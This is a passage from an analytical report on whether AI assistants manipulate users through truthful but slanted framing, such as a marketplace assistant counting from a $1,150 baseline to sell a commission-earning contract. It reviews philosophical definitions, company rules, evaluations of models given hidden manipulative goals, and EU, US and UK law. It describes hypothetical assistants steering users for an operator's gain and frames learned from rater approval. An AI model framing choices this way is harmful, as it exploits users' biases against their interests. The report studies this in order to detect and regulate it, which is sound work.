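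Cass Sunstein counts influence as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. The assistant's description is probably manipulative by this standard, since it works because the designer accepts the $1,150 baseline without asking whether it is the right one. But she has all the figures and could reflect on them, so the answer depends on how much engagement is sufficient. The definition is also too broad. Carroll and colleagues point out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking give people no new information, yet they don't seem clearly manipulative. And an assistant with no commission at stake would bypass the designer's reflection just as much if it happened to use the same words.

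In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. The designer can see the baseline, but she can't see why the assistant chose it or that another baseline would have led her to refuse, so the influence is hidden by their definition. It is less clear whether it exploits a weakness, because loss aversion may reflect a real interest in avoiding disappointment. But the assistant also relies on her habit of taking the baseline from whoever is speaking, which is harder to defend.

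Hiddenness is also an imperfect test of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target fully understands what is happening. If the marketplace displayed its commission rates beside the offer, the $1,150 baseline might still lead her to sign.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, drops the requirement that the influence be hidden. On his account, a manipulator wants to influence someone and doesn't care whether the method shows that person the reasons relevant to the choice. The operator in this case wants a baseline that sells contracts, and the same baseline would also sell worse ones. If the lower payment were $840 instead of $900, the contract would average $995, which is less than the fixed fee. On the 1992 value function, a designer whose baseline is $1,150 would still sign, because the contract scores −175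 and the fixed fee scores −185.

Klenk's account also explains why the same words can be innocent. If the designer had told the assistant that she needs $1,150 this month for a deposit on a studio, counting from $1,150 would show her how each option relates to her own goal. Klenk's is the most useful of the accounts for framing because it depends on how the speaker selected the description. That also makes it hard to apply, since nobody can tell from the words alone how the speaker selected them.

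Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use, but they do not settle on a definition. The designer's case shows how much each feature leaves undecided.

| Mark | What it means | In the designer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The influence increases the system's reward in training | Present if the operator trained the assistant to earn commissions |
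| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how its behavior serves an objective | The wording alone doesn't show it |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behavior | She sees the baseline but not the reason for it |
| Harm | She would have been better off without the influence | Depends on whether felt losses count |

If the operator wrote the commission into the assistant's instructions but never trained the assistant on sales, only the operator has the incentive.

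Harm is the hardest mark to apply. By signing, the designer earns $25 more on average than the fixed fee would have paid, so the frame helped her financially. But suppose that felt gains and losses count, and that she still compares her pay with $1,150 when it arrives. Under the earlier formula for felt losses, the contract is then worth about 744 units to her on average, while the fixed fee, measured from $1,000, would have been worth 1,000. An operator who cited the first calculation and a critic who cited the second would both have their facts right.

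A definition of manipulation that requires harm would also excuse any slanted frame that happened to turn out well. It seems better to treat harm as a reason manipulation matters in a given case than as part of its definition. Carroll and colleagues are similarly cautious, noting that some apparent manipulation, such as a default that increases organ donation, may be beneficial.

### Does having to choose some frame excuse the choice?

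Defenders of nudges often argue that this kind of influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food first, and an assistant has to start its description somewhere. On this view, the designer can't complain that a description influenced her if every other available one would have too.

The argument refutes the view that all influence is manipulation, which Carroll and colleagues also reject. A program that chooses the order of math exercises is supposed to change what students believe. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, makes a related point about assistants that steer users by asking questions and listing options. This steering helps users find what they want when the assistant's interests match theirs, but leads them to something else when those interests diverge.

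But the argument shows only that the assistant must use some frame, which is no reason to use the one that makes the operator the most money. A doctor may have to prescribe some antibiotic, but that doesn't excuse her for prescribing the one whose manufacturer pays her. The designer objects to the operator's reason for choosing the wording, and the operator could have chosen it for a different reason. It could have had the assistant count from the fixed fee because that is the sure alternative, or from whatever amount the designer said she needed.

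The premise is also weaker for a chatbot than for a cafeteria. An assistant can describe an offer from two baselines, one after the other, or ask the user which comparison matters to her. Neither method removes all influence, since one baseline still comes first, but together they make it harder for an operator to claim that it had to favor one frame.

### Frames that nobody intended

An assistant may use a slanted frame without being told to. Carroll and colleagues argue that, without other constraints, reinforcement learning from human feedback gives a system an incentive to win people's approval by any means available. They mention the suggestion that language models sound authoritative even when wrong because confident answers impress raters. Similarly, if users gave slightly better ratings to answers that open with the highest possible payment, training would make such openings more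 common, even though nobody had decided to favor risky contracts.

Whether a high opening counts as manipulation depends largely on intent. Carroll and colleagues want to distinguish systems that behave manipulatively by chance from those that do so systematically, but they find no agreed way to measure the difference. One approach they review is to consider whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. An assistant that its developer keeps retraining on ratings would adapt by dropping the high opening once users stopped liking it. Once training ends, the same model might keep using it.

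*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests getting around the puzzle by attributing intent to an AI based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the effects that someone could have foreseen. Foreseeability works much as it does in negligence, where a person can be at fault for a harm she did not intend.

This approach gives sensible answers when the training goal is money. Suppose the operator never mentions baselines and only trains the assistant to maximize commissions. The assistant learns to count from $1,150, and the designer reads the same words as before. It would be strange to excuse the operator because an algorithm rather than an employee found the wording. The approval case is milder, since the developer gains nothing in particular from the designer's contract. A developer who had no reason to expect the slant has made a mistake. Once someone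 has measured the slant and the developer leaves it in place, Klenk's description fits well, because the wording stays because of its effect on people, whether or not it shows them good reasons.

### Four tests and where they fail

One test is whether the assistant would disclose its reason for the frame. "I counted from $1,150 because the marketplace earns more if you sign" would probably make the designer wary, which suggests that the frame depends on her not knowing. The test is easy to apply and catches the most obvious cases, but it misses open manipulation such as guilt trips, and it assumes that the assistant can report its reasons accurately. A model that learned the baseline in training may say that it wanted to show the full range of payments, an acceptable reason that may have nothing to do with why it used that wording.

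A second test is whether the person would make the same choice under the opposite frame. The designer wouldn't, since she refuses when she counts from $1,000. Her reversal shows that the frame decided the matter, but not that anyone abused it. An honest adviser who described the same close offer from either baseline would fail too. An operator who used a slanted frame on someone who would have signed anyway would pass, despite having made the same attempt to sway them. The test is better for judging how much care a decision needs than for detecting wrongdoing.

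Carroll and colleagues discuss asking users how they want a system to affect them, and whether they approve of a change once it has happened. This third test is attractive because users set the standard themselves. But after the contract pays out, half the designers in this position have $1,150 and half have $900. The first group will probably be glad they signed and the second may not be, although the assistant treated both alike. People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it. It would be fairer to ask about the method before the client pays, specifically whether the designer would have wanted the assistant to pick a baseline according to its operator's commission. Even then, a platform that profits from the answer is a poor choice to run the survey.

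The last test is whether the frame follows the operator's interest. An auditor could hold the offer fixed, tell the assistant in some runs that contracts pay the higher commission and in others that fixed fees do, and compare the descriptions. If the assistant used $1,150 as the reference point in 70 percent of the first runs and 30 percent of the second, the commission would be affecting the wording. The auditor would need many runs because a single conversation may, by chance, show no sign of steering. According to the Bocconi University research, an assistant that doesn't know a user's preferences steers more effectively if it varies the order of its questions and suggestions.

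This test comes closest to the complaint about the operator, and it doesn't require anyone to infer intent. But it can miss a slant fixed by training, which may not change when the auditor changes the instructions, and frames learned from user approval, which may serve no particular operator. An operator's interest can also coincide with the user's. If the contract paid $1,300 or $900, recommending it would be good advice whatever the commission. The case for calling a frame manipulative is strongest when it meets both the fourth test and the second, meaning that the operator's interest determines the frame and the frame determines the choice.

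### What company rules cover

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, prohibited the assistant from steering users toward "an agenda of its own" (OpenAI, 2025). Steering could include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and selectively emphasizing or omitting viewpoints. This comes close to covering a slanted baseline, but in the marketplace case the agenda belongs to the operator, so the rule as worded doesn't clearly apply.

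Another rule in that version told the assistant not to pursue goals covertly or mislead people, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Developers could override this default with explicit instructions, although the document warned that using a model to mislead others might violate OpenAI's usage policies. In a separate and stricter commitment, OpenAI said it would not allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The document did not say whether a truthful baseline chosen to earn a commission would count as manipulation.

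OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec more than once, and published a new version on October 29, 2026. The new version is organized around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with its predecessor and found the strictest commitments unchanged. Users can still explicitly override many of the defaults.

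The new text also tells the model to raise consequences a user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as the decision itself. So an assistant that thinks the designer is too cautious can point out that the contract pays $25 more on average. It shouldn't quietly switch to the $1,150 baseline to get her to sign, even if it means well. Choosing between two accurate baselines is a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with such cases.

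*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, asks for honesty that includes being non-deceptive and non-manipulative, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The constitution treats a false impression created through selective framing as deception, even if each statement is technically true. This would cover the marketplace assistant if its wording led the designer to believe that $1,150 is the normal rate. If she knows the normal rate and the baseline only changes how the fee feels, she has no false belief, and whether the assistant broke the rules depends on what "non-manipulative" means.

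Models also do not always follow their written rules. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI says its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 older models, GPT-4.1 scored an average of 79 percent for following OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 percent for following Anthropic's rules.

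### Would current evaluations notice a slanted frame?

The largest of the recent evaluations, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was told not to invent information or deceive anyone. The rest read cards that favored one side.

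In the finance task, people divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. Those who initially opposed the fund the model favored were more likely to switch to it after a chat than after reading the cards. People who had chatted were also more likely to stake a small bonus on their decision. On both measures, the model told not to deceive did about as well as the one told to manipulate. The model therefore still had plenty of influence when it was told not to deceive, though much of it may have come from ordinary arguments.

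Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation broadly enough to include exploiting a person's biases, which could cover a baseline chosen for its effect. Their count of manipulative behavior is narrower. An AI judge looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
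- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3 percent of responses from the model told to manipulate and 8.8 percent from the other. It scored only the conversations about public policy, so there is no count for the finance task. A model that described every contract from its highest payment could score zero. The experiment might still detect the frame's effect on people's choices, but it couldn't separate that effect from the effect of good arguments. A low count offers little reassurance anyway, because how often the cues appeared did not consistently predict how much the model swayed people.

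Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including negotiations and office-style tasks. They varied whether the instructions demanded honesty or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how hard the task was. A model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.055, so we could not infer how a model describes job offers from a good result in a negotiation. The settings also gave models reasons to misrepresent the facts or their own future actions, whereas the marketplace assistant misrepresents neither.

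*CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in conversations of several turns. GPT-4o plays the human user, and a version of the same model judges the result. The simulated user may be a poor substitute for a person here, because Chandramouli and Gernand found GPT-4o more sensitive to framing than people usually are. A more basic problem is that the judge can see which baseline a model used, but it can't tell from one conversation whether the model would have used a different one if the commission had been on the fixed fee.

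## What does the law say about manipulative framing?

No general rule in European, American or British law requires a trader to use a gain frame rather than a loss frame, or to use a particular baseline. Some fields have set formats for disclosure. In other fields, the test under the main laws is whether a description deceived people or distorted their decision, and under the EU's AI Act there must also be serious harm. An accurate description can break these laws, but rarely because of its frame alone.

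Three cases help to find the limits:

- A streaming service's chatbot tells a customer who pays $15 a month that she will lose $60 a year unless she switches to the $120 annual plan.
- The marketplace's assistant describes the designer's offer from a baseline of $1,150 because the operator earns more on bonus contracts.
- An assistant opens every description with the highest possible payment. It learned this habit in training because users liked such answers, and nobody intended it.

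### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of the following are present:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort the behavior of a person or group.
3. The distortion works by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
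4. They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The wording of an offer could be manipulative even though it is in plain view and therefore not subliminal. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices say that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases. A baseline chosen to trigger loss aversion could fit that description. The guidelines contrast such techniques with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a friend's voice to run a scam.

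For the second and third elements, the guidelines draw on consumer law and require a substantial effect on someone's autonomy, not a minor influence. The designer can see every figure, so an operator could argue that she could make an informed decision even if the wording changed her choice.

Harm is the hardest element to establish. The guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and take into account how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The designer's contract pays $25 more on average than the fixed fee and at worst $100 less. If its lower payment were $840, the contract would be the worse offer, but she would lose only $5 on average. Fifty such contracts would cost her about $250, which a regulator seems unlikely to consider significant.

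A lack of intent may not protect a provider when the harm is serious. In one example from the guidelines, a provider builds a well-being chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous exercise. The prohibition applies if users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, even though the provider did not intend this. The guidelines also recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback.

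Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. The guidelines give the example of an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial difficulty. Loss aversion is not such a vulnerability, because it is not due to any of the listed circumstances. An assistant that used loss frames to sell expensive loans to people in debt would be much closer to being prohibited.

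Companies that break either rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, added a ban on "nudification" apps and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Neither change affects points (a) and (b). The Act otherwise requires little of ordinary chatbots, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) points out.

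### Consumer law and online platforms

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, in force since 2005, has a lower threshold because it doesn't require significant harm. Its general clause prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence (roughly the care and honesty people can expect of a trader) and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behavior. The Directive defines material distortion, in nearly the same words as the AI Act, as appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so leading her to a transaction she would not otherwise have chosen.

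Separate rules cover misleading and aggressive practices. A trader can mislead with true statements if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about, for example, the price or main features of a product. Leaving out information consumers need or hiding a commercial purpose can also be misleading. The main question for a true frame is therefore whether it leaves people with a false belief. The chatbot's claim that the streaming customer will lose $60 is correct if she stays for a year. If she leaves within eight months, the annual plan costs her at least as much as paying monthly. Omitting this condition would create more legal risk than using the word "lose".

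The EU's Court of Justice considered framing in *Compass Banca* (2024). An Italian lender had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, which the Italian court that referred the case described as framing. The Court of Justice held that the average consumer, though reasonably well informed and careful, may have biases that impair her decisions. But it also held that such a joint offer is not aggressive or unfair in all circumstances. Regulators can use psychological evidence of a bias, but to prove unfairness they also have to show that the bias would materially distort the behavior of a reasonably careful person in the particular case.

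The Directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. The designer uses the marketplace to sell her services, so the Directive doesn't protect her there. It would protect her if she were using an assistant with the same hidden commission to choose an electricity tariff for her home.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) may help her. It prohibits online platforms from designing, organizing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It protects business users as well as consumers, and a violation requires neither harm nor intent. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, quotes a recital that covers distortion "either on purpose or in effect".

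However, Article 25 applies only to online platforms, which publish content for their users, and it exempts the smallest companies. It usually covers marketplaces, but it doesn't cover a retailer's own chatbot. It also doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already covers. The exception for the Directive would exclude most consumer cases, including the streaming customer's, but not the designer's. If the assistant chose the designer's baseline by analyzing her personal data, the operator could argue that the GDPR applies instead, and that argument gets stronger the more closely the frame is tailored to her.

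In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for breaching Article 25. X used a blue checkmark to mark accounts as "verified", but anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check. The case shows that a single label can amount to deceptive design, though it didn't involve a label that was true.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, published on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. The act would carry over the directive's main rules on unfair, misleading and aggressive practices into a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and would add a chapter on digital practices.

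Article 10(1) would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the wording comes from the DSA but would apply to every trader with an online interface, so it would cover the streaming service's chatbot. The text could ban manipulation without requiring separate proof of distortion. But the word "otherwise" suggests that manipulation is one form of material distortion, in which case a truthful frame with a small effect would still be lawful.

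An annex would list ten dark patterns that are unfair in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, describes two other items that are closer to framing: presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and giving the impression that the highlighted option is the only one. The first resembles confirm-shaming, which the Commission had consulted on, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*. A button reading "No, I'd rather waste $60" could fall under that item, but a sentence that accurately states the $60 difference probably would not.

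The Commission kept the existing general clause, although some campaigners had wanted more. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, had asked for a ban on emotionally manipulative framing that pressures people or distorts their decisions. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for a new standard of "digital professional diligence", which a company would breach by exploiting its informational advantage over its users. That standard would have suited cases like the designer's, since the operator knows how each baseline affects sales and the user does not.

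Article 10(3) would let the Commission add to the list of dark patterns without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and would extend it to the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether new outright bans are too important to leave to the Commission. In principle, the Commission could use this power to blacklist a particular kind of framing.

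The proposal would also change who enforces the rules. At present the Commission coordinates national authorities but cannot enforce consumer law itself (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). Under the wider package it could investigate large cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, a figure that Foo and Biesemans also report in *EU threatens significant fines for unfair online trade practices* (2026). The rules would apply to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based, according to Freshfields' *Navigating the EU’s Digital Fairness Act*. They would take effect 12 months after the regulation enters into force. Under the timetable in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), everything would be in effect by 2030 at the latest.

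In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, the European consumer organization BEUC supports the plan. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, likes the blacklist because regulators have had little success proving unfairness case by case. Her main complaint is that the proposal often leaves people to protect themselves. For addictive features, which include certain AI interactions, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. She worries that companies could cite the switch to defend themselves against a charge of manipulation.

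She also asks how the new ban relates to the DSA, which the drafting leaves unclear. The DSA gives way to the old Directive on practices the Directive covers, and under the proposal, references to that Directive would be read as references to the new regulation. But the new regulation is also meant to give way where it overlaps with the DSA, so each law could defer to the other on a manipulative interface on a marketplace.

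The proposal also changes the test for vulnerable consumers. It would cover anyone whose judgment is impaired by a sufficiently grave misfortune or circumstance. Sibony and colleagues see this as progress because it recognizes that vulnerability can come from a person's situation and not only from age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough. Both have a point, since the new test covers more causes of vulnerability but requires the cause to be serious. A customer who is tired or short of money this month might not qualify, although a company could still detect her state and adapt its wording accordingly.

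### Shopping agents and chatbots under the proposal

Article 26 would regulate "automated systems", meaning software that can, without human intervention, take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains how the rules would work. On first use, a consumer would choose to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria she sets, or none. If the system's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the merchant, the system would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting she had chosen.

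This is the closest any of these laws comes to addressing the complaint about the marketplace. It requires the operator to disclose its reason for favoring an option, which would at least put the user on guard. But it doesn't regulate how the agent describes the options. An agent could disclose its commission and then use the highest payment as the reference point, which might still sway her.

Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that arranges loans or investments, where commissions and loss frames can do the most harm. An assistant that only explains offers doesn't seem to count as an automated system, because it produces no legal effects. If a trader runs that assistant, Article 10 would be the relevant rule. A court would have to decide whether sentences that a model composes during a conversation are part of how the trader designs or operates its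 interface. "Operates" seems broad enough to include them, but Article 10 fits fixed screens and buttons more naturally.

Commentators disagree about how much the agent rules achieve. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, thinks they fill a gap left by the DSA and the AI Act. According to Dolejš, Busch thinks the disclosure duty should keep agents from becoming "double agents". Sibony and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

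### The United States and the United Kingdom

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges the overall impression, so a literally true statement can be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires intent. A true frame is usually not deceptive, because it creates no false belief, and not unfair, because the customer can avoid the injury by doing the arithmetic.

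Several FTC cases have nevertheless depended on wording. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Under the settlement, Amazon must offer a clear button for declining Prime and can no longer label that button "No, I don't want Free Shipping". That label is an arguably true loss frame. But the case also concerned hidden terms and obstacles to cancellation, and a settlement doesn't establish that the label would have been unlawful by itself.

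A case against the ride-hailing company Lyft is closer to the designer's situation. In 2024, the FTC objected that Lyft had advertised that drivers could earn "up to" certain hourly amounts, which were based on the earnings of the top fifth of drivers. Lyft had also promoted guaranteed earnings for completing a certain number of rides. Some drivers thought the guarantee was a bonus on top of their fares, but Lyft paid only the difference if their fares fell short. Lyft paid $2.1 million and agreed to base its claims on typical earnings. So American law can treat a high reference point as deceptive when people mistake it for the normal outcome, and it protects gig workers as well as shoppers. The designer's case is harder to call deceptive, because the assistant tells her that she has only an even chance of receiving $1,150.

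California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a person's autonomy or choice. Consent obtained through a dark pattern is invalid. The regulations also require symmetry in choice, meaning the more private option must not take longer or be harder to select than the less private one. Offering only "Yes" and "Ask me later" fails this test because the person can't say no. In 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because turning off advertising cookies took two steps and turning them on took one. Symmetry is a useful standard because an official can check it without measuring anyone's behavior. But the rule covers only privacy choices, and nobody has extended it to the order or baseline an assistant uses when describing a job offer.

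In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the British version of the EU Directive in April 2025. Misleading or aggressive conduct is unfair if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. Much as in the EU, true information can mislead through its overall presentation. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine businesses up to 10 percent of global turnover without going to court. In 2024, under the earlier rules, it secured promises from the discount site Wowcher about countdown timers and claims such as "Running out!". Such claims are loss frames, but the authority was concerned that they gave a false impression of urgency.

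### How the three cases come out

The streaming upsell is lawful in all these legal systems as long as the chatbot states that the saving depends on staying for the year. Sixty dollars is not significant harm under the AI Act, and the sentence deceives nobody. An authority would also struggle to prove that it changed many decisions, since loss-framed appeals have little or no effect on persuasion on average. The risk rises if the chatbot shames the customer for refusing or keeps asking after she has said no.

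In the marketplace case, the hidden commission is easier to challenge than the baseline. If the assistant presents itself as a neutral adviser, American law could treat the undisclosed payment as deceptive. In 2020 the FTC settled with LendEDU, a website that had advertised objective rankings of financial products while selling the top positions. In Europe, the designer's best argument is Article 25 of the DSA, but it depends on the word "manipulates", which no court has applied to an accurate baseline. A consumer in the same position could rely on the rules against hiding a commercial purpose.

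Intent matters less in law than in many philosophical accounts of manipulation. Most of these rules depend on effects, so "the model learned it by itself" is a poor defense of a learned slant. The AI Act is a partial exception because it uses the word "purposefully", although the well-being example suggests a broad reading. The bigger obstacle is identifying a trader who is legally responsible. European consumer law covers practices connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. The company behind a general-purpose assistant supplies the assistant but doesn't sell the contract that the user asks about. If the slant makes the user accept a stranger's offer, neither the stranger nor the company has clearly used an unfair practice to sell the contract.

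### What proof of distortion would require

Nearly all these rules depend on comparing the decision a person made with the one she would otherwise have made. The best evidence would come from an experiment that assigns descriptions at random. In the earlier example, where 30 percent of freelancers signed under one baseline and 60 percent under the other, at least half of those who signed in the second group would have refused under the first baseline. The experiment cannot show which ones, so it is more useful to a regulator than to a freelancer suing for her own losses.

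Even with such a result, courts applying EU law use their own judgment rather than a statistical test to decide how the average consumer would typically react. No set percentage makes an effect "appreciable". A judge could accept that the wording changed the choices of 30 people in 100 and still conclude that a reasonably careful person would have compared the payments.

A deeper problem is what to compare the operator's wording with. If the assistant had not counted from $1,150, it would have described the offer in some other way. The operator's wording changed the designer's decision compared with a baseline of $1,000, but not compared with $900, because on the simple calculation she signs in that case too. The laws assume that there is an undistorted decision to compare with, and for close choices like hers there may not be one. Courts can avoid this problem by asking how an honest and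 careful trader would have described the offer, which is roughly what professional diligence means. Nobody has yet settled what that standard requires of a baseline.

Companies often have the evidence that regulators need. In a case that ended in 2023, the FTC accused the credit-score company Credit Karma of telling people they were "pre-approved" for offers, although almost a third of those who applied were turned down. The claim was misleading regardless of how people responded to it, but the company's own tests had shown that "pre-approved" attracted more clicks than "excellent odds", so it knew the wording affected behavior. EDRi wanted the new European law to make companies keep design logs and test their systems for fairness, which would create similar records for interfaces that nobody has yet compared with alternatives.

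A regulator could learn whether the commission affects a chatbot's descriptions from an audit that varies the commission. To show that the descriptions affect decisions, the regulator would still need data on real users, which usually only the operator has.

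## What have standard disclosure formats achieved?

Under laws against manipulation, courts decide afterwards whether a description distorted someone's decision. For some products, regulators instead prescribe the description in advance, so every seller has to give the same figures in the same way. The best of these formats help people understand and compare products, but most have changed behavior very little. Each format also gives readers a reference point, whether or not its designers meant it to.

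### Credit card costs

A 1988 law requires American credit card issuers to list their main interest rates and fees in a standard table when they invite people to apply. Bankers call it the Schumer box, after Charles Schumer, the congressman who sponsored the law. The annual percentage rate (APR) for purchases must appear in large type. An issuer that offers a low introductory rate must also show the rate that follows it, so the low rate isn't the reader's only point of comparison.

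The Federal Reserve tested drafts on consumers before it revised credit card disclosures in the late 2000s. Monthly statements at the time included an "effective APR" that combined interest and fees in one rate. People in the tests misunderstood this rate, even though it looked like a helpful summary, and the Fed dropped it.

The ordinary APR is easy to misread too. In *Navigating the disclosure trade-off*, Sheth, Hayes and colleagues report an online experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. Many participants assumed that a lower APR meant a lower total cost, which can be wrong when loans run for different lengths of time. A £1,000 loan at 40 percent APR, repaid monthly over six months, costs about £102 in interest. The same loan at 20 percent over three years costs about £308. Adding the total amount repayable helped participants find the cheaper product,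 even without a better understanding of the APR. Giving the APR for only one of two products made comparison harder.

### The minimum-payment warning

The CARD Act of 2009 added a warning to American credit card statements that paying only the minimum costs more interest and takes longer. A small table compares two ways of clearing the debt. Take a $3,000 balance at 18 percent interest, with a minimum payment of the month's interest plus 1 percent of the balance, and never less than $25. The table would look roughly like this:

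| Monthly payment | Time to clear the debt | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Only the minimum | 14 years | $6,500 |
| $108 | 3 years | $3,900 (saves $2,600) |

The format uses the minimum payment as its baseline, so the three-year plan appears as a gain of $2,600. Compared with paying the whole balance now, the same plan is a loss of about $900.

*Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards, which the act covers, with small-business cards, which it does not. An early version of the paper estimated that the disclosure raised the share of account holders paying the three-year amount by 0.5 percentage points, from a base of 5.7 percent. A later version found no evidence that the disclosure changed overall payments. The act's limits on fees had a far larger effect, saving consumers an estimated $11.9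 billion a year.

*Minimum payments and debt paydown* (2015) is slightly more favorable, putting the average increase in payments at $2 to $19 a month. But it also found that the share of monthly bills that cardholders paid in full fell by 1 percent after the three-year figure appeared. Although the format was meant to help people who pay too little, it seems to have led some people who used to clear their balance to pay less. Some may have taken the figure as a recommendation, while others may have compared their payments with it, so that paying in full felt like paying extra.

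The warning works better in hypothetical choices. The American Marketing Association's *Do Minimum Payment Warnings Help Consumers?* summarizes experiments by Linda Salisbury and Min Zhao in which it made people less likely to pay the minimum and more likely to pay the three-year amount. People in an experiment have the warning in front of them, but many cardholders never look at their statements, which American Banker's *Consumer Debt Habits Barely Budge Despite CARD Act's Nudge* gives as one possible reason for the weak results. Another possible reason is that the minimum payment has a stronger influence than the three-year figure.

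### Four futures for an investment

Since 2018, European law has required a key information document of up to three pages for packaged investments, such as structured products and investment-linked insurance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014* (2014) aims to help ordinary investors understand and compare these products, which it calls PRIIPs. The document contains a risk score, the costs and four performance scenarios: stress, unfavorable, moderate and favorable. Each scenario shows what an investor might get back, usually from an investment of €10,000.

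The €10,000 invested is an obvious reference point, but the scenarios add others. Suppose the moderate scenario shows €12,000 after five years and the investor ends up with €11,000. She has gained €1,000 but has €1,000 less than the document led her to expect.

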